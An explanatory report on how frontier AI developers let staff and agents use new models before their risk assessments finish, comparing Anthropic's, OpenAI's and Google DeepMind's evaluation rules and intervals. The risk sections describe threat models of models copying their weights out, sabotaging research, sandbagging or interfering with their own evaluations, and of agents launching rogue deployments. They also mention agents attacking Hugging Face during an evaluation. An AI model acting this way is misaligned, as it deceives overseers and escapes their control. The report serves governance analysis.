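# Staff use of new frontier AI models before their risk assessments are complete

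## What happens between training a model and formally judging its risks?

Frontier AI developers, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. All four have published policies on testing new models for severe dangers, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and on what they will do if a model has them. The tests take time, and the company's staff start using the model in the meantime because it already runs and is usually better than anything they had before. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the period of internal use before a possible public release at weeks or months. It gives roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Part of that period can fall before anyone has formally decided how dangerous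 the model is.

### From pretraining to a usable checkpoint

A frontier AI model is a neural network, made up of simple, connected computing units. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers arrive at those numbers. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, which post-training then refines for use. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, adjusting the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely.

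During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment. Staff can use a checkpoint while training continues. Developers also make variants, such as a "helpful-only" model that complies with every request, including harmful ones. Researchers use it to see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

A model often has no clear completion date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, and that since early 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A model can therefore become considerably more capable in the weeks after pretraining ends, when staff first get access to it.

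### Frameworks, thresholds and determinations

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google the Frontier Safety Framework. The policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, includes a typical threshold, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

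Developers use three main methods to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, and these differ a lot in the time and effort they take. A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the company already considers safe, which takes days. A bottleneck assessment checks the model for particular skills that experts think amateurs lack and would need to cause a disaster, such as practical laboratory know-how. The Frontier Model Forum says this takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something worrying turns up. In a threat simulation, people or agents attempt a safe imitation of the whole dangerous task. For biology, testers can compare how novices perform with and without the model.

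Someone at the company has to interpret the scores and formally decide whether the model has reached a threshold. This decision is called the capability determination. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a written report went to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision. If they chose to go ahead, they told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. Anthropic has since replaced that policy with version 3.0 (February 2026), which introduced periodic published assessments of its models' risks, called risk reports.

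When the evidence doesn't show confidently whether a model has reached the threshold, the developer can make a precautionary designation and treat the model as if it has. Several developers did something like this in the year before the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, releasing models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

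The interim period runs from a model's first usable version to its capability determination. Interim safeguards are the protections a developer applies during that period. Developers also need a way to decide when a model has changed enough to test again. One measure is effective compute, the amount of training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

### The order of events, and why the steps overlap

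In principle, the sequence begins when training produces a first usable checkpoint. The assessment team runs quick automated tests on it, which the Frontier Model Forum calls leading indicators, to check whether the model is much more capable than its predecessors. Staff then get access, followed by the full assessment, the written determination and public release.

An invented calendar shows how this plays out when training doesn't stop to wait.

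| Date | Training | Assessment | Staff and agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Checkpoint A, the first usable version | Automated benchmarks begin | No access |
| 13 March | Reinforcement learning continues | Scores are well above the last model's | 300 engineers start using A |
| 23 March | Checkpoint B | Team prepares the full assessment | B replaces A; coding agents switch to B |
| 30 March | Checkpoint C, the candidate for release | Two-week bottleneck assessment of C begins | B stays in use |
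| 13 April | Minor fixes | Experts review the results | C replaces B |
| 15 April | Training is over | Written determination on C | C stays in use |
| 28 April | | | Public release of C |

The interim period here lasts 37 days, and someone outside the assessment team is working with the model on 33 of them. Nobody ever fully assesses A or B, though engineers and agents do real work with both.

The company could have denied staff access until 15 April, but it would have gone a month without its best tool. It could also have assessed A in full before handing it over, but that would have taken up to two weeks, and B would have existed by then. The results for A would have been only limited evidence about B, because the reinforcement learning in between was meant to make the model better. Testing very early is also difficult, as the Forum notes that a benchmark may be a poor guide to a model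 before fine-tuning. The overlap can therefore be explained without bad faith, because the tests are slow and the model keeps changing.

Outside evaluators usually get involved late. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) observes that third-party evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. An outside tester who received checkpoint C in April would start after staff had used it for several weeks, and could not learn from the interface what B had been doing.

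### Three kinds of internal use

"Internal use" covers activities with little in common. Evaluators, for example, use a model to learn about it. They give it artificial tasks, often in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Afterward, they keep the measurements and can discard the model's output.

Employees use the new model in their work. For example, an engineer asks it for a function, reads the result and adds it to the company's product or training code. At least in principle, a person checks the model's output before it has any effect.

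An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can work through many steps without a human approving each one. Inside a developer, an agent may read and change the codebase, launch experiments and use the company's computing clusters. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models for dangerous abilities, studied such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to the newsletter Secure AI Now's account of the report in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the agents often have permissions comparable to those of human employees, and METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of what they do.

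In this report, internal deployment means making a model available to employees or internal tools for practical work, as distinct from testing it. Other sources define deployment more broadly or more narrowly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues from the research organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available for access or use exclusively within the developing organisation, which, read literally, includes use by evaluators. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines deployment as releasing a system as a standalone model, an application or a service, so 300 engineers using checkpoint A might not count. The Frontier Model Forum blurs the line between testing and deployment by listing the sharing of a model with red-teamers, people who attack it to find its weaknesses, among "limited deployments".

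The definitions reflect a disagreement about where harm comes from. If the main worry is that people with few resources will misuse a public chatbot, the danger begins with wide release, and assessment can wait until shortly before then. The Frontier Model Forum reasons this way about low-resource misuse, though it makes exceptions for models that might act autonomously, deceive their testers or be worth stealing. Critics focus on the risks behind those exceptions. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares pre-release testing to crash-testing cars, which makes sense when the buyer bears the risk, but argues that a powerful model can endanger the public while still inside the company. METR therefore wants developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before "widespread internal usage". It doesn't specify how many users count as widespread, so it is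 unclear how early the testing must happen.

### What sets internal deployment apart

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the summary published with the full study, lists three distinguishing features of internal deployment: lower safeguards, privileged access and privileged application.

A model used inside the company may run with fewer safeguards than the version customers get. Developers can use a model at any stage of its safety training, including before that training starts. Safeguards often make a model less useful, so there is pressure to relax them for staff. A company also has less incentive to maintain them internally, because an internal failure may damage its reputation much less than a public one. The internal model may also have wider permissions, which Stix and colleagues sort into reading (code, data, algorithmic secrets), writing (new code and tools) and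 executing (running the code, or merging it without review).

Privileged access is the ability to use a model before the public can. A company might give it to all staff, including contractors, to selected teams, or only to its leadership. Other AI systems can be users too. Narrow access reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, but also the number who would notice misuse. Insiders may also be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every request. An employee who could do so freely might tell the model to act in that employee's own interest.

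Privileged application concerns what the model does once someone has access. Stix and colleagues describe increasing levels of delegation, from light help with professional queries, to taking over part of a workstream, to acting as a virtual worker that decides how to run a project. They worry most about the model being applied to AI research itself.

Much of this was conjecture in April 2025, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had no public evidence of what permissions internal systems held. METR's study has since provided some of that evidence. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, identify nearly the same three dimensions: a different configuration, privileged access and high-stakes applications.

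### The risks of the interim period

Misuse by insiders is the most familiar risk. An employee or contractor could use the model for a cyberattack, steal its weights, or tamper with the next training run so that later models are secretly loyal to that person. All this is possible with a fully assessed model too, but before the determination the company doesn't know how much the model would help a rogue employee, and a helpful-only variant wouldn't refuse.

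The second danger is harmful action by the model itself. It might copy its own weights out of the company's control or quietly sabotage research. It might also underperform on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models, and the employees who use them, often have access to safety evaluation pipelines. A model in use during the interim period could therefore, in principle, interfere with its own risk assessment.

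They recommend that a developer argue for the safety of internal use on three grounds: means (can the model do the harm?), motive (would it?) and opportunity (would the company's controls let it?). While the determination is pending, the answer on means is incomplete because nobody has yet established that the model is incapable of the harm. The argument therefore relies more on access controls, monitoring and whatever evidence there is about the model's inclinations.

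METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected their robustness to rise substantially within months. METR saw the companies' most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, which is far more access than outsiders normally get. The finding still deserves some caution, because the companies could withdraw silently or redact non-public information, and because the assessment covered each company's agents in general, without singling out models that were still awaiting a determination.

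The third risk comes from staff using an untested model to build its successor. Models can write training code, generate practice data and grade the outputs of other models. A flawed or hostile model could corrupt any of this work, and the damage could compound with each new model and be hard to detect. Apollo Research describes a loop in which an internal system speeds up research, the research produces a more capable system, and that system takes over the researcher's role.

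METR argues that stopping internal use also stops the risks from that use, whereas the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist. The first claim seems too optimistic when staff use the model to work on its successor. If the risks are judged too high on 15 April, the company can cut off access that afternoon, but the code that checkpoint B merged in March will still be in the codebase, and any training data the checkpoint wrote may already be in the next model.

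### Why somebody has to use the model first

A practical objection to all this is that a company can't learn how a model behaves at work without using it for work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, so tests before deployment need to be combined with limited, monitored deployment and the ability to pause or roll back. The Frontier Model Forum likewise allows for detailed assessment alongside limited deployment if the developer already has safeguards that would suffice across the range of possible results.

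Apollo Research considers the same practice hazardous. It says developers may discover dangerous capabilities through failures during "dogfooding", a company's use of its own product, when they should have found them through testing. Both views can be right, because real use reveals behavior that tests miss, and some of that behavior does harm when it appears.

The objection is also much stronger for some risks than for others. Watching an agent work in a real codebase for a few weeks can show whether it respects its permissions, which an artificial test may never show. It would show almost nothing about whether the model could help a novice produce a pathogen, because engineers don't ask it to. Testing for that takes a controlled trial with actual novices. The need for realistic use is a good reason to give the model to evaluators and to a small group of staff under close monitoring. Giving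 it to the whole company, or to agents with an employee's permissions, needs a further argument.

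## How often must a model be assessed while it is being trained?

A developer can't fully assess every checkpoint, so the early safety frameworks called for a new round of tests when either effective compute had grown enough since the last round or enough time had passed, usually three months.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies and found that nine had provisions on how often to evaluate models. The exceptions were Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA.

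### Compute and the calendar

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as the same improvement on relevant tasks that the company would get by training the older model with K times as much compute. If a new model is trained with three times as many operations as the old one, and better algorithms make each operation twice as effective, effective compute has grown sixfold.

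Effective compute measures a model's performance in units of computation. Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining, using the model's performance on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. Anthropic called how to do this an open research question and said it might replace the method.

Assessing a model at regular time intervals accounts for improvements that this measure misses. After pretraining, a model improves through fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behavior), better prompts, and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Anthropic had no metric for the combined effect of these, so it used the number of months elapsed.

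OpenAI promised tests after the smallest increase in compute. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for evaluations before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. It set no calendar interval for the tests, but OpenAI's preparedness team had to report monthly to the company's leadership and board. Google DeepMind (2024) was "aiming" to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's 2025 policy sets the compute threshold at a fourfold increase and the time interval at six months. The interval was three months in the policy's first version, from September 2023.

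### A run that grows thirtyfold

If effective compute grows by a factor of N over a run, and the developer tests each time it has grown by a factor of k, the number of tests before the end is the whole-number part of

log N / log k.

For a run that grows 30-fold, a twofold rule gives log 30 / log 2 = 4.91, so four tests. A fourfold rule gives 2.45, so two, and a sixfold rule gives 1.90, so one. (If N is an exact power of k, the last test falls due just as the run ends.)

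Anthropic measures the growth from the last model that went through a comprehensive assessment. This makes sense because a partly trained model that is still weaker than its assessed predecessor hardly needs testing.

The same rules look different when measured in days. In an invented example, a 90-day pretraining run uses a fixed number of chips and the same algorithm throughout, and ends with 30 times the old model's effective compute. Compute accumulates evenly, so the new model matches the old model's effective compute on day 3.

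| Trigger | Tests fall due on | Days left after the last test | Growth after the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Days 6, 12, 24 and 48 | 42 | 1.9-fold |
| Fourfold | Days 12 and 48 | 42 | 1.9-fold |
| Sixfold | Day 18 | 72 | 5-fold |

The twofold rule produces twice as many tests as the fourfold rule, but the extra ones come on days 6 and 24, when the model is still far from its final strength. Both rules leave the last six weeks untested because each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the tests get further apart as the model gets stronger. Under the twofold rule, a team that began a two-week assessment on day 6 would still be working on it when the next one was due on day 12, so the rule is practical only with quick automated tests.

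The example also stops at the end of pretraining, about when staff get access. In the earlier hypothetical calendar, checkpoints A to C appeared within three weeks, so assessments every three months could easily miss all the change between them.

### Safety buffers

A model keeps gaining capabilities between tests, so a test that detects a threshold only after the model has crossed it comes too late. Developers therefore planned tests that would warn them in advance. Google DeepMind called its tests "early warning evaluations" and wanted each to have a result that would flag when a model might reach a threshold before the next round. If a model triggered this warning and the safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add other protocols such as more precise tests.

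The safety buffer is the distance between the alarm and the threshold. Suppose a model would reach a dangerous threshold at effective compute T, and the developer sets the alarm at T/b, where b is the size of the buffer. If a model is just below the alarm and its effective compute can grow by a factor of k before the next test, it will reach at most kT/b, which is below the threshold as long as k is smaller than b.

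With a sixfold buffer and a fourfold trigger, the model reaches at most two-thirds of T before its next test. The remaining factor of 1.5 has to cover any gains from fine-tuning and any growth during testing. A sixfold trigger with the same buffer would leave no margin for either.

All of this assumes that the developer can estimate T, which means forecasting how a dangerous skill will improve as compute grows. Anthropic tried to work with a sixfold buffer under its first policy. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, it admitted that its evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the buffer (Anthropic, 2026). The company's techniques couldn't give confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

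Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. That is reasonable while progress stays smooth, but a developer would most need the buffer if capabilities jumped abruptly, and rough extrapolation from smooth progress would be least reliable then.

Under the 2025 policy, testers make only informal forecasts of how much further training and better elicitation (getting a model to show its full ability) will raise the scores before the next comprehensive round. The policy also sensibly allows the Responsible Scaling Officer to limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase if a model is just below a threshold, until stronger safeguards are in place. In the formula, this means the company can reduce k when it suspects that T is near.

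### Anthropic's late evaluation and the six-month interval

In the same log entry, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason step by step) and best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts). The company clarified how it defined the interval and extended it to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

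The three-day delay hardly matters, and Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting it, but doubling the interval between assessments from three months to six matters much more. The company had a real reason for the change. A hurried test that leaves out chain-of-thought prompting can make a model look weaker than it is, and the company may then rely on that result until the next round. But Anthropic could instead have kept a quick automated test every three months and done the more demanding work every six, or allowed itself a few extra weeks to finish each assessment.

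The later policy does separate quick tests from thorough ones, but the thorough ones still depend on the longer interval. A preliminary assessment asks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that had a comprehensive assessment. It counts as notably more capable if either

- automated tests in areas relevant to the risks show an improvement worth at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or
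- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements have accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer can also order a comprehensive assessment without either condition. Otherwise the policy requires no further testing.

A comprehensive assessment is much more demanding. The company has to identify the most likely ways the model could cause a catastrophe and run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the skills to cause one. Testers must use versions of the model without safety training, because that training could hide those skills, and must account for the tools a realistic attacker would have.

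This arrangement avoids spending weeks assessing a model that is barely different from the last, but it handles fine-tuning poorly. A model with 3.9 times the effective compute and five months of fine-tuning meets neither condition, even though the combined gain could be large. It is also unclear how much of a sudden gain from reinforcement learning the compute test would capture, because Anthropic's definition of effective compute refers to improvements from a pretrained model. If the compute test misses a gain, assessment depends on how much time has passed, which looks like a poor fit now that capability gains come increasingly from post-training.

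### Risk reports every three to six months

In version 3.0, Anthropic introduced risk reports, which appear every three to six months and assess the risks across all its deployed models. The company therefore now has to explain its reasoning at regular intervals, whatever its estimate of effective compute. A report on several models can also cover the safeguards they share, which a test of one checkpoint would not show.

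The drawback of a fixed reporting schedule is that a model could go from first staff use to release between two reports. If a six-week period of internal use, the minimum for Claude Mythos Preview, starts at a random point in a 13-week reporting cycle, the chance that it contains no scheduled report is 7 in 13, or 54%. With a 26-week cycle, the chance is 20 in 26, or 77%.

Anthropic partly addresses this question with off-cycle updates on the risks of individual models, and it refined its approach to them in version 3.3 of its policy, in May 2026. How much these updates help depends on which models the policy requires the company to cover, and when.

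Shortly before it introduced risk reports, Anthropic was already using a trigger based on a model's capability rather than on compute or months. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, because it was finding one of its thresholds harder to rule out. That threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out required more subjective assessments than it would like. Running the same tests twice as often would not have removed the need for those assessments.

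### OpenAI and Google DeepMind move away from fixed numbers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced a beta version that April, argues that advances in reasoning can give models new abilities with less training than before, so the company can develop and release better models more often. It concludes that OpenAI needs both "scalable evaluations" (automated tests that can keep up with that pace) and periodic "deep dives" to check those tests. A deep dive might involve human experts attacking the model or a trial in a biology laboratory.

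The scalable tests measure proxies for a dangerous ability. OpenAI decides in advance what score would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. If the score is below that, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, may conclude that the model hasn't reached the threshold and recommend nothing further. The group can instead ask for a deep dive if it wants more evidence.

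The argument about pace is convincing. A rule that requires a new assessment only when effective compute doubles could miss a model that improved greatly through a modest amount of reinforcement learning, while an automated test can run on every new version. But frequent automated testing relies more on the proxies. If a proxy fails to detect some ability, running it on more checkpoints won't help, so much depends on the deep dives, and OpenAI set no interval for them.

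The twofold trigger is also missing from the new framework, and OpenAI doesn't mention its removal in its list of key changes. The tests now come before a "covered deployment", such as the planned external release of a frontier model. OpenAI will assess a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. This approach depends heavily on such forecasts, which Anthropic had found difficult to make six months earlier. If a company wrongly forecasts that a model will be safe, it may not run the test that would reveal the mistake.

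OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document covering the company's legal obligations, says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, a schedule it adopted alongside the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that the risks have changed. Under this wording, OpenAI can largely decide for itself when to do any of this during training.

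Google DeepMind has moved in a similar direction. The section on assessing models in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) has neither the sixfold figure nor the three-month one. The company carries out its risk management process "as appropriate" on various checkpoints, before and after deployment. Its firmest commitment is to do a full capability assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, though it may skip this for low-risk cases such as release to a few trusted testers.

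For later versions, Google DeepMind examines various checkpoints when a post-training run finishes. It considers factors such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and may add a light version of its early warning tests. If a version planned for external release has improved enough to undermine the earlier case for its safety, the company does another full assessment.

In one respect this is better than the old rule, because the check comes just after post-training has changed the model, whereas a check every three months might not. Google DeepMind also kept the safety buffer and sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. It may test more often if progress is shrinking the buffer. But without a fixed interval, an outsider can't tell whether the company has tested late. Anthropic could report being three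 days late only because it had set a deadline.

### Do any of these intervals make staff wait?

The compute and time triggers determine when an assessment team should gather evidence, but they don't require anyone else to stop using the model. In the 90-day example, the twofold rule requires a test on day 48. An engineer with access to the day 47 checkpoint could keep using it during the test, and switch to a newer one on day 50, without breaking the rule. OpenAI's beta framework also defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact", so its limits on deployment did not obviously apply to use by employees.

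A test result could still affect staff. Under the same framework, a finding of "high" risk before safeguards required OpenAI to tighten security, which might mean immediately limiting access to a named list of people. A company can't act on a result until it has one, and in the example, a company that relied on the sixfold rule alone would have no new result for the last 72 days.

Anthropic's 2025 policy comes closest to limiting the interim period itself. Under it, testing and the capability determination should "ideally" finish within about a month of the model becoming notably more capable. The company in the earlier invented calendar would roughly meet this target, with 33 days between the high scores and the determination, even though its engineers were using the model during that time. The month starts with the increase in capability, whether or not anyone is using the model, and the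 timing rule doesn't provide for withdrawing access if the assessment runs over.

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires some agents to be tested before staff use them. Every covered model must go through the scalable evaluations before deployment, and covered deployments include significant agents used only inside the company, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. None of the assessment intervals in the other frameworks requires testing before staff use. OpenAI's requirement depends on someone classifying the agent as significant and the advance as substantial, and it may not cover an engineer who simply asks a new model for code.

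A rule that makes people wait for evidence has to name something they can't do until they have it. OpenAI set such a rule for training in August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation and it found signs that its coming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller runs and evaluations first. It now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, and said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. A similar rule for staff access would keep engineers from using a checkpoint until it had passed a particular test, however many days or doublings had gone by.

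## Do the framework texts let staff use a model before its risks are determined?

The framework texts mostly let staff use a model before its risks are determined. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires employees to wait for a capability determination in every case, and Google DeepMind's safety reviews cover only some large-scale internal use. The exceptions are narrow, and most depend on how the company itself classifies the model.

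A developer can permit staff to use a model before its risks are determined, either openly or through rules that only make sense if staff already have the model. It can also forbid such use until some condition is met, or not mention it. Because these policies are voluntary, an engineer who opens an unassessed checkpoint breaks no rule if the policy doesn't mention staff use, so leaving it out has much the same practical effect as permitting it. The difference matters more to outsiders, who can later ask whether a company that permitted staff use met any conditions it attached.

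### Anthropic's version 2.2 nearly made staff wait

Anthropic has long treated employees' use of a model as a form of deployment. In an early text of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic lists misuse by internal users among "deployment risks". In version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic describes its deployment standards as measures for safe use by customers and by "internal users (i.e., our employees)". A condition on deployment therefore seems to apply to staff use too.

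Version 2.2 allows Anthropic to "deploy or store" a model in two situations. In the first, the model's capabilities are far enough below the thresholds. In the second, they have passed a threshold, but the company has put the stronger safeguards in place and confirmed that the model is still some way below the next threshold. For a model that counts as notably more capable, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its capabilities are far enough below the thresholds.

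On a strict reading, staff can't use a notably more capable model until those two people have decided. In the earlier invented calendar, the 300 engineers who got checkpoint A on 13 March would have had to wait until mid-April.

Anthropic never says this explicitly, though, and the wording gives two reasons to doubt the strict reading. First, the same condition governs storing a model, and nobody can assess a model without storing it. The condition therefore can't forbid everything before the decision, and if "store" has to be read loosely, perhaps "deploy" does too. Second, the condition concerns what the model can do, not what the company has established about it. If checkpoint A was harmless, the engineers met the condition in March, even though nobody knew that until April.

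The strict reading still seems better. Under version 2.2, Anthropic has to show that a model is well below the thresholds, and must act as though the model has crossed them if it can't. It would be odd to require that proof but let the whole engineering department use the model before Anthropic has it. But where Anthropic set out its aim of finishing the tests and the decision within about a month, it didn't say who could use the model in the meantime, though such an instruction would belong there.

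In other respects, version 2.2's rules on staff use were clearly lenient. A model below the "notably more capable" mark needed no further testing, so employees could use it immediately. A model that had crossed a threshold also faced lighter requirements for internal use than for public release. From October 2024, according to the changelog attached to Anthropic's policy, such a model had to pass intensive red-teaming to be made generally available, while internal use required "a combination of access controls and monitoring".

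If a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could also approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. This let people use the model before the permanent safeguards existed. The company still had to make the capability decision first, because the temporary measures applied only after it had concluded that the model needed the stronger safeguards.

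### Version 3.0 replaces the decision with a report

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that kind of unconditional commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its standards for each threshold are now recommendations to the whole industry, and it says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

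Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. If it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In April 2026 Anthropic also clarified that it can pause whenever it thinks appropriate, which allows it to keep a model from staff but doesn't require it to.

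People no longer have to wait for the capability decision before using a new model. Risk reports have taken over much of that decision's role. Under version 3.0, a report covers every publicly deployed model, but it covers an internal model only when Anthropic determines that the model could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

The condition works badly as protection during the interim period. The policy requires nothing until Anthropic has made a judgment about the model, and a new model starts without one, so no report on it is due until then. The condition does make sense for deciding what to write about, since a report on every minor internal variant would be long and not very useful.

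Once Anthropic determines that an internal model poses these additional risks, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis in the latest risk report. The policy sets no deadline for the determination itself. If staff start using a model on 1 March, and Anthropic makes its determination on 10 April and publishes the discussion on 10 May, it has complied with the policy, but staff have used the model for ten weeks before the public can read the discussion. Anthropic would also have complied if it had made the determination in June.

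The 30-day period implies that staff may use a model before its risks are determined, because it begins when Anthropic determines that it has an "internally deployed model" of the relevant sort, and by then people inside the company are already using the model. Another clause implies the same permission by requiring each risk report to review decisions made between reports to deploy such models internally, and to discuss "whether they appear reasonable in light of any noteworthy new information".

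The look-back may make executives more careful, since they know the company will have to defend their decisions in public. A record of past decisions could also show whether the company tends to give access too early. But the look-back can't undo harm, such as a flaw that the model put into the training code months earlier.

Version 3.0 does contain one trigger that doesn't depend on a judgment about danger. At a minimum, a risk report must cover any internal model that Anthropic is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Anthropic can apply this trigger before it knows how dangerous a model is, because it knows what it is using the model for. But the terms are loose, so a model that does most of a team's research while a human approves each major step might not count as fully autonomous. When the trigger applies, Anthropic has to write about the model, but nobody has to wait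 to use it.

It is also unclear who must approve staff access. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions", which could easily cover giving a new model to employees. But Anthropic doesn't say which decisions are relevant, and the same officer makes the judgment calls in interpreting the policy. The chief executive and the officer approve each risk report and any plans that follow from it, but by then staff may have been using the model for months.

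About once a year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could check that a risk report came out on time, or that a discussion appeared within 30 days of the determination. The reviewer would find it much harder to check whether staff got a model too early, because the policy has no procedure for giving staff access.

### What Anthropic changed by version 3.4

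Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, still doesn't require staff to wait until a model's risks are determined before using it. However, its rules on which internal models Anthropic must write about differ from those in version 3.0.

Version 3.0 compares an internal model with Anthropic's public models. Under version 3.4, the 30-day deadline applies when an internal model's risks significantly exceed those of every model, released or not, for which Anthropic has already published a risk analysis. If Anthropic has published an analysis of one powerful internal model, a second model of about the same strength no longer needs its own.

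Under the policy, Anthropic compares each new model with the last one it analysed publicly, which avoids repetition while still accounting for gradual increases in risk. Suppose Anthropic deploys five internal models in a row, each slightly riskier than the last, and publishes nothing about any of them. The fifth might not differ significantly from the fourth, but the differences from the last publicly analysed model accumulate and should eventually trigger a new analysis.

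Another change narrows the risks that count. In version 3.0, these came from all the thresholds in the company's recommendations, including those for chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.4, the only risks that count for an internal model are greater risks of "high-stakes misalignment" (an AI system in a sensitive position carrying out sabotage) or of automated research. Chemical and biological risks still count when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model to the public.

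There is a good argument for this, since few employees will ask a coding assistant how to make a pathogen. The argument is weaker for theft, because a thief can take an unreleased model. Anthropic recommends that developers guard against theft of a model's weights for both of its chemical and biological thresholds. Yet if an internal model became much more useful to a weapons programme and its other risks hadn't grown significantly, Anthropic wouldn't have to publish a separate analysis until release.

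Each report also now describes Anthropic's models as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. If the coverage date is 1 June and the report comes out on 1 July, a model that staff received on 5 June won't necessarily be in it, and the next report may not appear until the following January. The 30-day rule could lead to an earlier analysis, but only if Anthropic determines that the model's risks are significantly greater.

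It is less clear whether short-lived checkpoints are covered. In the invented calendar, checkpoint B was in use for three weeks before C replaced it, so B might no longer be in use on the coverage date. The clause on past decisions is presumably meant for such cases, but it covers only "in-scope" models, which Anthropic defines partly by whether they are in use on that date. A sensible reading would include B if it had posed the relevant kind of risk.

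The coverage date is new in version 3.4. The new comparison and the narrower list of risks in the 30-day rule probably date from version 3.3, in May.

Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet its legal duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and other regulation. It calls the Responsible Scaling Policy its voluntary safety policy. A gap in that policy doesn't settle what the company must do by law.

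### OpenAI tests some internal agents first

OpenAI's rules are firmer for some internal agents. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers agentic systems, "including significant agents deployed only internally", if they represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, so this wording may change.

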